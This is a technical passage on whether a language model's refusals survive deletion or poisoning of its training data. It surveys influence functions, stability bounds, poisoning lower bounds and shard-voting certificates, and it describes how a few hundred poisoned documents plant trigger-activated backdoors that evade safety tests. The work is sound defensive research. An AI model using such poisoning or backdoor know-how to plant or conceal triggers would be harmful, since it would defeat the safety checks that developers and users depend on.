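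The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The largest model trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, and the extra text did not weaken the attack. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training tokens. A budget for additions should therefore be an absolute number of documents. For a large model, a rule that allowed changes to 0.001% of the data would permit several times more documents than the attack needs.

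Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they attacked safety directly. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on harmless instructions, harmful questions with refusals, and harmful questions with a trigger and harmful answers. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples, and the amount of clean data had little effect. The model still refused harmful questions when the trigger was absent.

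The alignment property as defined can miss this attack. If the fixed set of harmful requests contains no triggers, a poisoned model can comply with none of them and pass. A certificate for that property would be true but would give no protection against the attack. The property must also cover requests with added phrases, and since nobody knows the attacker's phrase in advance, the definition would have to allow for any short addition to the prompt.

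Adding harmless-looking data can also make a model less safe. Reddy and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a model on 100 harmless examples whose gradients resembled those of harmful answers. Attacks then succeeded more than 70% of the time, compared with 13% after fine-tuning on 100 random examples. Those 100 examples were the whole fine-tuning set, so the same number might have less effect in a mixture of a million examples.

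These results show that a large model can learn a narrow behaviour from a few hundred documents, but they don't measure the effect of deleting documents. If a safe behaviour is equally narrow, such as refusing one unusual kind of request, it may depend on a similar number of documents, and deleting them might remove it.

### Predicting a deletion without retraining

Retraining for every possible deletion is out of the question, so researchers estimate each example's effect from a single trained model. This is data attribution, and influence functions are the classic method. Give every training example $z_m$ a weight $w_m$, normally 1, so that training minimises the total loss $\sum_m w_m\,\ell(\theta,z_m)$. Let $\phi(\theta)$ be the behaviour of interest, for example the probability that the model gives a certain harmful answer. At the minimum $\theta^*$ the slope of the total loss is zero.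 A slight increase in $w_m$ moves the minimum in the direction $-H^{-1}\nabla_\theta\ell(\theta^*,z_m)$, where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the loss curves. The chain rule then gives the formula that Paulo and colleagues start from:

$$\frac{d\phi}{dw_m}=-\nabla_\theta\phi(\theta^*)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\ell(\theta^*,z_m).$$

Deleting the example changes $w_m$ from 1 to 0, so the predicted change in behaviour is minus the influence. If training on the example pushes the weights in a direction that makes the harmful answer more likely, the influence is positive and deleting the example should make that answer less likely.

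For a model with 7 billion weights, $H$ has about $5\times10^{19}$ entries, so nobody computes it exactly. Paulo and colleagues approximated it with EK-FAC. They also tried leaving $H$ out and measuring only how closely the two gradients point in the same direction, which worked almost as well for choosing which data to delete.

*Concept Influence* replaces $\phi$ with the strength of a concept inside the model, such as a direction in its internal activations that corresponds to "evil" answers. A faster version skips gradients and measures how strongly each training example activates that direction. It scored 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, while ordinary influence functions took 1,161 seconds, not counting the time needed to approximate $H$. Training on a full set of real assistant conversations raised the "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3, while training on only the 5% that the faster version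 ranked safest gave 0.8 with the same ability to follow instructions. The method sometimes failed completely when the training data were far from the behaviour in question, for instance when training on incorrect mathematics made a model more "evil".

Influence scores carry over only partly from one model to another. Paulo and colleagues found that scores from two training runs of the same model had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlation was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for bad car advice and sometimes negative for career advice. Deletions based on another model's scores still worked, but less well than those based on the model's own scores. Reddy and colleagues got useful results for three models from the gradients of a single model with 0.6 billion parameters, so a small model can find some of the examples that matter. But it probably can't find the worst deletion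 for a large model, which a developer needs to set a ceiling on the budget.

### Why influences do not add up

Most methods predict the effect of deleting a group of examples by adding up the influences of its members. This can fail badly when the examples teach the same behaviour. Suppose ten examples teach a model to refuse requests for forged prescriptions, and each halves the chance that it complies. With all ten, the model complies $2^{-10}$ of the time, or about 0.1%. The influence formula predicts that each deletion adds 0.07 percentage points, so deleting all ten should raise the rate to about 0.8%, still below a 1% threshold, but the rate actually rises to 100%.

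The calculation fails because each example looks unimportant while the other nine are present. Deleting ten random examples from a large dataset would rarely remove more than one of these, and the sum would then be about right. The sum is wrong when a deletion removes related examples together, as it often would in practice. *How to sketch a learning algorithm* (Gunn, 2026) makes the same criticism of additive methods, and adds that extra computation cannot reduce their error, because the error comes from assuming that effects add.

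Gunn's alternative keeps track of interactions between examples. Let $w_i$ now be the extent to which training ignores example $i$, so that 0 means normal use and 1 means deletion. In the simplest case, each training step becomes

$$\theta_i=\theta_{i-1}-(1-w_i)\,\nabla\ell_i(\theta_{i-1}).$$

The final behaviour is then a function $f$ of all the $w_i$, and its Taylor series around normal training is

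$$f(\mathbf w)=\sum_{r\ge 0}\big\langle \mathbf T^{(r)},\mathbf w^{\otimes r}\big\rangle.$$

The term for $r=1$ contains the separate effects of single examples, the only effects an additive method uses. The term for $r=2$ contains the interactions of pairs, the term for $r=3$ those of triples, and so on. In the forged-prescription example, adding the pairs raises the prediction for deleting all ten examples from 0.8% to 3.1%, which already exceeds the threshold. Including every term up to $r=10$ raises it to about 91%.

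The difficulty is that, for 150,000 examples, $\mathbf T^{(2)}$ has 22.5 billion entries and $\mathbf T^{(3)}$ has more than $10^{15}$. Gunn avoids computing them by carrying out all of training with short polynomials in an unknown $z$ instead of ordinary numbers. The scheme picks a random direction $\psi$, a list of $n$ complex numbers with one for each training example, and sets the examples' weights to $z\psi$. After training, the coefficient of $z^r$ is $\langle \mathbf T^{(r)},\psi^{\otimes r}\rangle$, a random summary of all the interactions among $r$ examples. The scheme repeats this for $q$ random directions and stores the results.

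To predict a deletion $D$, it combines the stored summaries:

$$f(\mathbf 1_D)\approx\sum_{r=0}^{t}\binom{n+r-1}{r}\,\frac1q\sum_{i=1}^{q}\big\langle \mathbf T^{(r)},\psi_i^{\otimes r}\big\rangle\,\langle\psi_i,\mathbf 1_D\rangle^r,$$

where $\mathbf 1_D$ is 1 for the deleted examples and 0 for the rest, and $t$ is the highest order that the scheme keeps. The final version replaces the plain average with the median of several averages, which makes large errors rarer. The expensive part does not depend on which behaviour the developer will ask about, so a regulator could add new harmful requests to the test later without forcing a new round of training.

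### The stability condition and the cost

The scheme comes with a proof, under a condition that Gunn calls stability. It differs from algorithmic stability, which bounds the effect of changing one example. Gunn's condition requires the interactions to shrink quickly as more examples take part:

$$\big\|\mathbf T^{(r)}\big\|_F\le\frac{\alpha(B)}{B^r}\quad\text{for every } B>0 \text{ and } r\ge1.$$

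The left side is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and $\alpha$ measures how sensitive the behaviour is. The prediction for a deletion of at most $k$ examples is then within $\varepsilon\cdot\alpha(4\sqrt k)$ of the truth with probability at least $1-\delta$. The resources needed for training, storage and prediction each increase by a factor of roughly $\log(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$.

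That factor is large in practice. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the proof's settings require about 60,000 random directions, each of which costs more than a normal training run. The constants are probably loose, since Gunn used only 500 directions in an experiment. But even 500 runs of Olmo 3's post-training would cost about $220 million at the earlier estimate of $440,000 per run. The same money would pay for a developer to retrain the model 500 times, leaving out a different set of examples each time.

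The value of $\alpha$ matters just as much. In the forged-prescription example, the smallest value that Gunn's definition allows is about 0.85 for one deletion and about 80 million for ten. The guarantee is therefore useful for one deletion, but for ten it is worthless unless $\varepsilon$ is below about one in ten billion. This is a toy case, and real predictions could be much better than the guarantee. Still, the calculation suggests that the bound is weakest for groups of examples that can replace one another, where the additive methods also fail.

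In a very small experiment, Gunn trained microgpt, a miniature language model, for 1,000 steps on a list of names. The task was to predict how much worse the model would do on the name "max" if the 18 names containing an "x" were deleted. Predictions that included interactions were more accurate than the additive prediction. Estimates of the size of $\mathbf T^{(r)}$, for $r$ up to 100, shrank fast enough to satisfy the condition. Gunn did not test how this changes with more data or a bigger model, so nobody yet knows whether the condition holds usefully for a model that people would deploy.

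### From one prediction to all deletions

Even a perfect prediction covers only one set of examples, and a certificate has to hold for every set that the budget allows.

Making Gunn's predictions accurate for all the sets at once is not the main obstacle. The theorem allows a failure probability of $\delta$ for each set, so a developer could divide $\delta$ by the number of sets. The number of random directions needed depends on $\delta$ only through its logarithm, so covering every deletion of ten from 150,000 safety examples multiplies that number by only about 23 with the settings above. This is an inference from the theorem, and Gunn does not propose it.

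A developer would still have to find the set of examples whose removal has the worst predicted effect. With an additive method, this only requires sorting the examples by influence and taking the top ten. Once interactions count, the worst group of ten may not include any of the ten examples that matter most separately, and no known method finds the worst group efficiently in every case. The developer would also need a proven value for $\alpha$. Gunn's estimates come from a sample of random directions, so they are evidence about the typical size of the interactions but not a proof.

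Gunn's scheme needs a quantity that varies smoothly with the model's weights, such as the model's loss on a fixed refusal. A harmful-response rate that depends on sampled answers and a judge's yes-or-no decisions is hard to put in that form. A developer could predict the loss on refusals instead, but would have to show how a change in that loss affects the harmful-response rate in the requirement. The scheme also predicts the result of retraining with the same random choices, while the version of the requirement proposed earlier uses a new seed.

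Predictions are more useful for choosing what to test. A developer can apply the method Huang and colleagues used on votes to refusals. The developer ranks the examples in the deletion class by influence, grouping near-duplicates and records from the same person to avoid missing redundant sets, then deletes those predicted to weaken refusals most and retrains. If deleting 200 records makes the model fail, the budget has to be below 200, or the developer has to add more refusal examples from other sources and test again.

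## What learning theory says the guarantee must cost

Learning theory can sometimes show that a deletion budget is too large for every possible training method, whereas a retraining experiment can show this only for one dataset and one method. Most of the theorems concern classifiers, which give each input one of a few labels. The nearest equivalent in a chatbot is the decision to refuse or answer a request.

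### How much one example can change the loss

A learning algorithm has uniform stability if deleting one training example never changes its loss on any input by more than a small amount. Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, introduced the definition. For a training procedure $M$, a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ and a loss $\ell$, it requires

$$\big|\ell(M(\mathcal{D}),z)-\ell(M(\mathcal{D}\setminus\{i\}),z)\big|\le u\quad\text{for every }\mathcal{D},\ i\text{ and }z,$$

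where $i$ is the deleted example and $z$ is any test example. The condition covers every dataset, so it still applies after the first deletion, and $k$ deletions change the loss by at most about $ku$.

For some simple methods, this is enough for a certificate. Suppose a company's chatbot has a filter that scores each request and blocks those with a positive score. The filter is a support vector machine, a method for separating two classes, trained with a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on large weights. If the inputs have length at most 1, Bousquet and Elisseeff's theorem implies that deleting one of $n$ examples changes any score by at most $1/(2\lambda n)$. With 100,000 examples and $\lambda=0.01$, that is 0.0005, so a request with a score of 0.5 stays blocked after nearly 1,000 deletions, whichever examples are deleted. This application is an inference from the theorem, and it doesn't cover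 the chatbot itself.

Language models learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly picks some training examples and moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss on them. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, bounded its stability when the two datasets have the same size and differ in one example. Their simplest theorem needs a convex loss, meaning one shaped like a bowl. It also needs a limit $L$ on the steepness of the loss, a limit $\kappa$ on how quickly the slope changes, and step sizes $\alpha_t$ no larger than $2/\kappa$. After $T$ steps,

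$$u\le\frac{2L^2}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_t.$$

The proof compares two training runs, one on each dataset. At most steps both runs use the same example, and with a convex loss such a step cannot increase the distance between their weights. With probability $1/n$ a step uses the example that differs, and the distance grows by at most $2\alpha_tL$. Adding up the expected growth and multiplying by $L$ gives the bound. Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026) note in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* that the convex bounds are known to be tight, so a better proof would not improve the bound much.

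The loss of a neural network is not convex, so even a step on the same example can push the two runs apart. For this case Hardt and colleagues assume that the loss lies between 0 and 1, that step sizes never increase, and that step $t$ has size at most $c/t$. They then get

$$u\le\frac{1+1/(\kappa c)}{n-1}\,(2cL^2)^{\frac{1}{\kappa c+1}}\;T^{\frac{\kappa c}{\kappa c+1}}.$$

This proof works because training usually takes many steps before it reaches the example that differs, and by then the steps are small.

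The result depends heavily on $\kappa$. With a million examples, a million steps, $L=c=1$ and $\kappa=1$, replacing one example changes the loss by at most 0.0028, and the bound becomes useless at 354 replacements, where it passes 1, the largest possible loss. With $\kappa=9$, the bound for one replacement is 0.30, and it becomes useless at four. The training of large language models also doesn't meet the theorem's other conditions. Step sizes usually rise during a warm-up period, and developers use optimisers such as Adam, which rescales the step for each weight. The theorem therefore gives no usable bound for these models.

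### Why a small change in loss can hide a harmful answer

Suppose a model refuses a certain request 99.5% of the time, so its loss on the refusal is $-\ln 0.995$, or about 0.005. A 1% threshold lets the refusal rate fall to 99%, where the loss is about 0.01. The loss can therefore rise by only about 0.005. Even the better of the two bounds above allows a rise of 0.0028 per replaced example, so it guarantees that the model stays within the threshold after one replacement but not after two.

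A useful bound requires measuring stability on a continuous score, like the filter's, rather than on the decision to refuse. Bousquet and Elisseeff point out that when a classifier outputs only yes or no, and the loss counts errors, $u$ can only be 0 or 1. It is 0 only if the algorithm returns the same classifier whatever the data. Even with a continuous score, the bound covers only requests whose score is far enough from the boundary.

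Some weaker definitions of stability limit only the change in average error over all inputs, so they can miss a complete failure on a rare request. If a request makes up one in 10,000 inputs, a switch from always refusing it to always complying changes the average error by 0.0001. Ten such requests could fail without violating a limit of 0.001. Uniform stability limits the change on the worst input instead, but Hardt and colleagues average that change over the randomness of training, so a single training run can still exceed the limit.

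Poisoned data can make a model more sensitive to changes in the clean data. Boudou and colleagues studied training across many machines, some holding poisoned data, with a rule that discards outlying updates. For convex losses, if $f$ of $m$ machines are poisoned, the worst-case effect of changing one honest example grows by a term of order $f/(m-f)$. With 5 poisoned machines out of 100 and 1,000 examples on each, that term is roughly 5,000 times the ordinary effect of one example, ignoring constants. A stability figure calculated for clean data could therefore be far too low.

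### An adversary who knows the request

The stability bounds apply to particular training methods. Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, asked what the best possible method could achieve. In their setting, an adversary sees the test input, replaces up to a fraction $\eta$ of the training examples, and succeeds if the resulting model mislabels that input. The learner does not know which input the adversary has in mind. For a test input $x$ with correct label $y$, the error they study is

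$$\Pr_{\mathcal{D},(x,y)}\big[\text{some }\tilde{\mathcal{D}}\text{ within }\eta n\text{ replacements of }\mathcal{D}\text{ gives }M(\tilde{\mathcal{D}})(x)\neq y\big].$$

The answer depends on the VC dimension $d$, a measure of how flexible a set of classifiers is. It is the size of the largest group of inputs that the classifiers in the set can label in every possible way. For straight lines in a plane, $d$ is 3, because lines can separate the corners of a triangle in all eight possible ways, but no four points can be separated in all sixteen.

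In the realisable case, some classifier in the set labels everything correctly. Hanneke and colleagues prove that the best achievable error is then of order $d\eta$ for the least favourable data, and a method that splits the data and takes a vote attains this rate. The rate does not depend on the size of the dataset, so replacing 1,000 examples out of a million is about as damaging as replacing 100 out of 100,000. If the number of replacements is fixed at $k$, however, collecting more data helps, because $\eta = k/n$ shrinks as $n$ grows.

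The theorem shows how the error scales, but its constants are too loose for calculating a budget. The proof gives a lower bound of $d\eta/32$, capped at 1%, and an upper bound of $42d\eta$. With $d=100$ and $\eta=0.001$, these bounds are 0.3% and 420%, so the upper bound is useless. Hanneke and colleagues did not try to find the best constants.

In the agnostic case, even the best classifier in the set makes some errors, at a rate they call OPT. Their method achieves an error of at most $C\cdot\mathrm{OPT}+O(d\eta)$ for some constant $C$. They also prove that no deterministic learner can guarantee much less than $2\cdot\mathrm{OPT}$ on all data. For example, if the best classifier is wrong about 1% of requests, perhaps because labellers disagreed about borderline cases, a deterministic learner could be wrong about roughly 2% under attack. It was still an open question when they wrote whether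 a randomised learner could do better.

### The same limit with deletions only

The adversary in the lower-bound proof relabels every copy of the test input. A simplified derivation, not a theorem from the paper, gives a similar limit with deletions alone.

Take $d$ unrelated kinds of request, each making up just under a fraction $\eta$ of the data. For each kind, a separate coin toss decides whether the right response is to refuse or to answer. The rest of the data is easy. In $n$ examples, each kind appears just under $\eta n$ times, so someone who knows which request is coming can delete every example of its kind. The remaining data carry no information about that coin toss, and any learner will be wrong half the time. A random test request belongs to one of the $d$ kinds with probability just under $d\eta$, so the error is about

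$$d\eta\times\frac12=\frac{d\eta}{2}.$$

With $d=100$ and $\eta=0.001$, these kinds make up about 10% of requests, and the error is about 5%. The number of examples of each kind varies by chance, so the derivation needs to set each kind's probability slightly below $\eta$. In a dataset of a million examples with a budget of 1,000, a kind with probability 0.0009 appears about 900 times and almost never more than 1,000. The error is then 4.5%.

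Here the adversary can choose a different deletion for each request. The requirement proposed earlier is easier to meet, because it allows only one deletion for the whole list of requests, and 1,000 examples cover only one of the 100 kinds. The penalty of order $d\eta$ therefore comes from protecting each request separately. A regulator might still want that protection for requests as dangerous as those for nerve agent instructions.

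A developer can also choose which way the model errs. If the model refuses whenever the training data give no guidance, it never complies with a harmful request in this example, but it refuses every harmless request whose examples were deleted. The error is still $d\eta/2$, all of it from needless refusals. This result would satisfy a one-sided requirement, but the condition on usefulness would limit the needless refusals. The same default protects much less against additions, because an attacker can add examples that teach the model to comply.

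### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

The VC dimension describes a whole set of classifiers, so it is hard to relate to a particular refusal. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) proposes a limit for each input. Let $n$ now be the smallest number of clean examples from which some learner can label that input correctly with a fixed probability, such as 90%. The conjecture is that with $N$ training examples, no learner can tolerate more than about $N/n$ changes. An adversary who adds and removes that many examples on average can reduce any learner to guessing.

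If learning to refuse a certain request takes 500 clean examples and the dataset has 50,000, the limit is about $50{,}000/500=100$ changes, or 0.2% of the data. Intuitively, with 100 changes, a random sample of 500 examples would contain one changed example on average. The conjecture leaves out a constant factor, so the real limit could be several times higher or lower.

Wang and colleagues proved the conjecture in several simple cases. In one, the inputs have nothing in common, so the learner has to memorise a label for each. With $m$ equally common inputs, it needs on the order of $m$ examples, and each input appears about $N/m$ times in a training set of $N$ examples. Deleting those copies removes all the information about the input, so deletions alone are enough. In another case, the data in each class cluster around a central point.

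The general statement seems to have been neither proved nor refuted. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) still treats it as a conjecture. According to the paper, the conjecture may also overestimate the damage from attacks that only add data and aim to lower overall accuracy. That is another reason to keep a limit for single requests separate from a limit on the failure rate over a list.

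Experiments on images fit the conjecture. Wang and colleagues trained classifiers on automatically altered copies of the training images, which lets a model learn more from each original. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the classifiers reached the same accuracy with half the data, and the number of changes that a voting method could certify roughly doubled. On a set of traffic signs, they needed only a quarter to a third of the data, and the number of certifiable changes more than tripled.

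Ordinary training may fall far short of the limit. If $n$ is fixed, $N/n$ grows with the dataset, but the attack by Souly and colleagues needed about the same number of documents whether the model trained on 6 billion tokens or 260 billion. This is consistent with the conjecture, which limits only what the best possible learner can achieve. The extra clean text also probably taught the models nothing about the attackers' trigger phrase.

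### Rare requests and memorisation

Some behaviour depends on a single example. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, measures this by training with and without example $i$, which has input $x_i$ and label $y_i$:

$$\mathrm{mem}(i)=\Pr\big[M(\mathcal{D})(x_i)=y_i\big]-\Pr\big[M(\mathcal{D}\setminus\{i\})(x_i)=y_i\big].$$

If the difference is large, for instance above 0.5, the model has memorised the label.

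Feldman argues that accurate learning often requires memorising individual examples. Real data tend to contain a few common kinds of input and a long tail of rare ones. In a dataset of $n$ examples, many kinds appear exactly once. Some of these are so rare that they will hardly ever come up again, while others have a frequency of around $1/n$ and together make up a noticeable share of future inputs. A learner that has seen only one example of each kind cannot tell the two groups apart, so it has to memorise both to get the useful ones right.

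The theorem puts a price on failing to do so. In the basic version, with correct labels,

$$\text{error}\ \ge\ \text{lowest possible error}+\rho\,\mathbb{E}[\text{one-off examples the model gets wrong}],$$

where $\rho$ is the expected frequency of a kind that appeared exactly once. Feldman works out a case with 50,000 kinds and 50,000 examples, in which the $j$-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to $1/j$. About 17% of the examples are one-offs, and each one that the model fails to fit adds at least $0.47/n$ to the error. If the model fits none of them, the total is about 8 percentage points. With ten possible labels some guesses are right, which brings it to about 7 points, the figure Feldman gives. By the same reasoning, a choice between refusing and answering would cost about 4.

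This conflicts with output stability. Suppose one training example shows that a model should refuse to explain how to disable a hospital's backup generator, and nothing else in the data implies it. A certificate for one deletion means that the answer is the same with and without that example. Without it, the model can only guess or fall back on a default, so with it the model must do the same. The developer can let the example teach the refusal or certify that the answer does not depend on it, but not both. Training methods that limit memorisation, such as differentially private training, therefore reduce accuracy, and Feldman's theory predicts that the loss is greatest for rare groups.

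One remedy is to add examples of each rare kind of request, since a kind with $k+1$ examples still has at least one left after any $k$ deletions. With a budget of 500 deletions and 10,000 rare kinds, that would take about 5 million examples, more than thirty times the 150,000 safety examples in the Olmo 3 fine-tuning data. If the budget covers only personal records, one synthetic example of each kind may be enough, because nobody can have it deleted. For the long tail, narrowing the deletion class therefore requires far fewer examples than keeping it broad. This calculation is an inference from Feldman's argument and assumes that a model can learn each refusal from one example.

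The experimental support comes mostly from classification. In follow-up work that Feldman describes, removing memorised examples from image datasets made models significantly less accurate. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first to test the theory on language tasks, and a survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), counts such language studies as support. According to the survey, it is unclear how far the formal results extend to typical datasets, and memorising can hurt when many labels are wrong.

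*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorised examples can help a model handle new combinations of rare features. If so, deleting the generator example might also weaken refusals of requests that combine generators with another rare subject. Nobody appears to have tested this for refusals.

### What carries over to a large language model

The convex gradient-descent bound can cover a small classifier trained on top of a neural network whose weights stay fixed, but not the whole network. The non-convex bound applies to neural networks in principle, but it requires conditions that normal language-model training does not meet.

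The lower bound of Hanneke and colleagues holds for every learner, including neural networks, but only on worst-case data. A network with billions of weights surely has $d$ above 320, so when $\eta$ is 0.001 there is some data on which its error is at least 1%. Actual refusal data may be much easier. The bound rules out a guarantee based on the network's design alone, so a developer also has to show something about the data or the training method. The Lethal Dose Conjecture, if true, would also cover every plausible learner.

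Feldman's result applies to any learning algorithm, but it assumes that the model cannot infer the right label for a rare kind of example from the other data. A pretrained model often can. Its pretraining data covers hospitals, generators and patients on life support, so a few hundred refusals on other subjects may be enough for it to refuse the generator request too.

One case that Wang and colleagues proved shows how much this could matter. They consider a learner with a perfect feature extractor. The extractor already groups inputs of the same class, so the learner only needs to learn each group's label, and the number of examples it needs depends on the number of classes instead of the number of inputs. With 10,000 unrelated kinds of request and a million examples, the limit for a learner that has to memorise is on the order of 100 changes. If a perfect extractor reduces the problem to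 two groups, harmful and harmless, the limit is on the order of several hundred thousand.

No real model has perfect features, but the number of examples needed seems to be low. The models in *Refuse without Refusal* learned from only 256 safety examples to refuse most harmful requests. If 256 is a fair estimate of $n$, a set of 150,000 safety examples could tolerate at most about 590 changes, up to the unknown constant. That is close to the budget of 500 in the sample requirement, though standard fine-tuning might tolerate far fewer.

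Pretrained knowledge helps least with rules that a model could not guess. For example, a company may decide that its chatbot should discuss the doses of some legal drugs but not others, and the model could not infer which ones from general knowledge of medicine. The model has to learn such rules from specific examples, so the developer should keep those examples outside the deletion class.

The low value of $n$ also depends on the pretraining data. If people can have pretraining documents deleted too, $n$ has to include the documents from which the model learned to recognise harm, and nobody has measured how many there are.

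## Certifying by splitting the data and voting

Hanneke and colleagues reached the best possible error rate by splitting the training data and taking a vote. The same idea gives certificates for real neural networks because it doesn't need the assumptions about the loss or step sizes that the gradient-descent bounds depend on. Levine and Feizi published the standard version for classifiers in *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020), and Ghitu and Wicker extended it to language models.

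### How a vote limits the effect of one example

Deep Partition Aggregation divides the training data into disjoint parts, called shards, and trains a separate model on each. A hash function, a fixed rule that turns an example's content into a number, determines its shard. For each new input, every model votes for a label, and the label with the most votes wins. A fixed rule settles ties.

The hash has to depend on the example alone, so that deleting an example affects only one shard and therefore one vote. If a developer instead assigned examples to shards in turn, with example 1 going to shard 1, example 2 to shard 2 and so on, deleting example 1 would move every later example into a different shard and could change every model.

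In the worst case, that one model switches its vote from the winner to the runner-up. The winner loses a vote and the runner-up gains one, so the gap between them shrinks by two. After $k$ changes, at most $k$ models have switched and the gap has shrunk by at most $2k$. If $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the votes of the winner and the runner-up, the winner is certain to stay ahead when

$$v_1-v_2\ \ge\ 2k+1.$$

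Suppose 20 models vote on a harmful request, with 16 for refusing and 4 for answering. The gap is 12, so the certificate covers $k=5$ changes, which leave refusal ahead by at least 11 to 9. Six changes could produce a 10–10 tie, which is safe if the developer's tie rule favours refusal. Seven could reverse the result. Replacing an example counts as two changes because it can affect two shards.

This argument also deals with the randomness of training. After a deletion, the developer retrains only the affected models and keeps the others unchanged, so the differences between runs that Chang and colleagues measured do not affect those others. The developer can retrain the affected models with any seed, because the proof already assumes that they vote as badly as possible.

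The shards must have no other connection, though. Levine and Feizi had to correct a published training script that adjusted the brightness of images with constants calculated from the full training set, which would have let one changed image affect every model. A language-model developer could make a similar mistake by removing near-duplicates across the whole dataset. If someone deletes the copy the developer kept, the discarded copy returns to the dataset and may land in another shard, so one deletion could change two votes.

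### How many shards to use

Even a unanimous vote of $S$ shards certifies fewer than $S/2$ changes, apart from ties. The sample requirement's budget of 500 deletions therefore needs at least 1,001 shards. With 150,000 safety examples, each model would learn from about 150, fewer than the 256 used for the models in *Refuse without Refusal*. Using 256 examples per shard would give 585 shards and a budget of at most 292. That is about half the rough limit of 590 changes calculated earlier from the Lethal Dose Conjecture. This fits a result of Wang and colleagues that the method is within a constant factor of the best possible if the conjecture holds and the method uses the most data-efficient learner.

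A developer can reduce the number of shards by counting people instead of records. If the hash uses only the account number stored with each conversation, all of a user's conversations go into the same shard, so erasing that user can change only one vote. The company described earlier expected requests from 600 people a year, covering up to 24,000 records. It would need 48,001 shards if it counted records, but 1,201 if it counted people. This is an inference from the proof, which allows any hash that depends only on the training example. The same approach works for publishers who may withdraw a whole collection.

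Adding shards can also shrink the certified budget. The last column of this table, from Levine and Feizi's experiments, gives the number of changes at which half the test images are still correctly classified and certified.

| Dataset | Training images | Shards | Accuracy | Certified changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 60,000 | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 60,000 | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
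| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 50,000 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 50,000 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 50,000 | 1,000 | 44.5% | None |

Recognizing digits is easy enough that 3,000 models can still reach a good answer by voting, even though each is trained on about 20 images and is right only half the time. On harder tasks, models trained on little data disagree, and the gap in votes between the top two answers becomes too small to certify much.

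The accuracy lost by splitting the data should be measured against a single model trained on all of it. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) reports this comparison on 1.28 million small photographs in 1,000 categories. The single model was right 52.5% of the time, three shards 35.9% and sixteen shards 18.3%. Using sixteen shards therefore lost about two thirds of the single model's accuracy and gave very little protection, since sixteen shards can certify at most seven changes, or eight if ties go to the original prediction.

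Accuracy fell less, from 97.0% to 83.2%, on an easier version of the task that counted an answer as right if the correct category was among the top 100 guesses. Choosing between refusing and answering is easier still, and a pretrained model has already learned a lot about harm, so refusal accuracy may fall much less. Wang and Feizi suggest training one model on a small fraction of the data to see whether it is accurate enough, which takes little compute. A developer who wants 1,001 shards can fine-tune on a thousandth of the data and measure the harmful-response rate before training the rest of the models.

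### Why text is harder than labels

A classifier votes once among a few labels, while a chatbot may write 100 tokens, each chosen from a vocabulary of about 50,000. If every model wrote a full answer and the system counted identical answers, 20 differently worded refusals could get one vote each. Ghitu and Wicker therefore have the models vote on one token at a time. The system adds the winning token to the text, and all the models continue from there.

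The certificate for the tenth token assumes that the first nine are unchanged. If a deletion alters the third, the models vote on the tenth in a different context and the calculation no longer applies. A passage is therefore certified only for the smallest number of changes certified for any of its tokens. If the votes on a three-token passage certify 7, 2 and 5 changes, the whole passage is certified for 2. With two changes or fewer, the first token stays the same, so the models vote on the second in the same context, and the same reasoning applies to the third.

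Ghitu and Wicker sampled tokens with a little randomness in their experiments, but the proof treats each model's vote as fixed. A developer who wants the guarantee should take each model's most likely token or fix the random draws.

Used this way, the method certifies output stability, so any rewording counts as a failure. If the models split their votes between "I", "Sorry" and "Unfortunately", the gap is small and there may be no certificate, even though all three words begin a refusal. Certifying output validity, which rules out only harmful text, requires counting the votes differently.

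### Counting the votes a harmful answer needs

Targeted Partition Aggregation, Ghitu and Wicker's method, computes how many models would have to change their votes for a particular harmful token to win. Suppose 10 of 20 models vote for "I", 8 for "Sorry" and 2 for "Sure", where the first two begin refusals and "Sure" begins the harmful answer. One changed vote can produce a 9–9 tie between the refusals, so "I" is not certified against even one change unless it wins ties. Many more votes would have to change for "Sure" to win.

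The cheapest attack always takes a vote from whichever rival is ahead and gives it to "Sure":

| Changed shards | "I" | "Sorry" | "Sure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| 1 | 9 | 8 | 3 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | 7 | 8 | 5 |
| 4 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| 5 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 8 |

With five changes, "Sure" can tie, and with six it can win outright. The validity certificate therefore covers up to five changes if ties never go to the harmful token, and up to four if they might.

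In general, let the harmful token $t$ start with $v_t$ votes. After $m$ changes it has at most $v_t+m$, so it wins outright only if every rival $i$ falls to $v_t+m-1$ or below. An attacker can arrange this exactly when

$$\sum_{i\ne t}\max(0,\;v_i-v_t-m+1)\ \le\ m.$$

For $m=5$ in the example, the left side is $4+2=6$, which is too many. For $m=6$ it is $3+1=4$, so the attack works.

The formula that Ghitu and Wicker print gives a different answer:

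$$r=\Phi+\left\lfloor\frac{(V-\Phi+1)\,s}{s+1}\right\rfloor.$$

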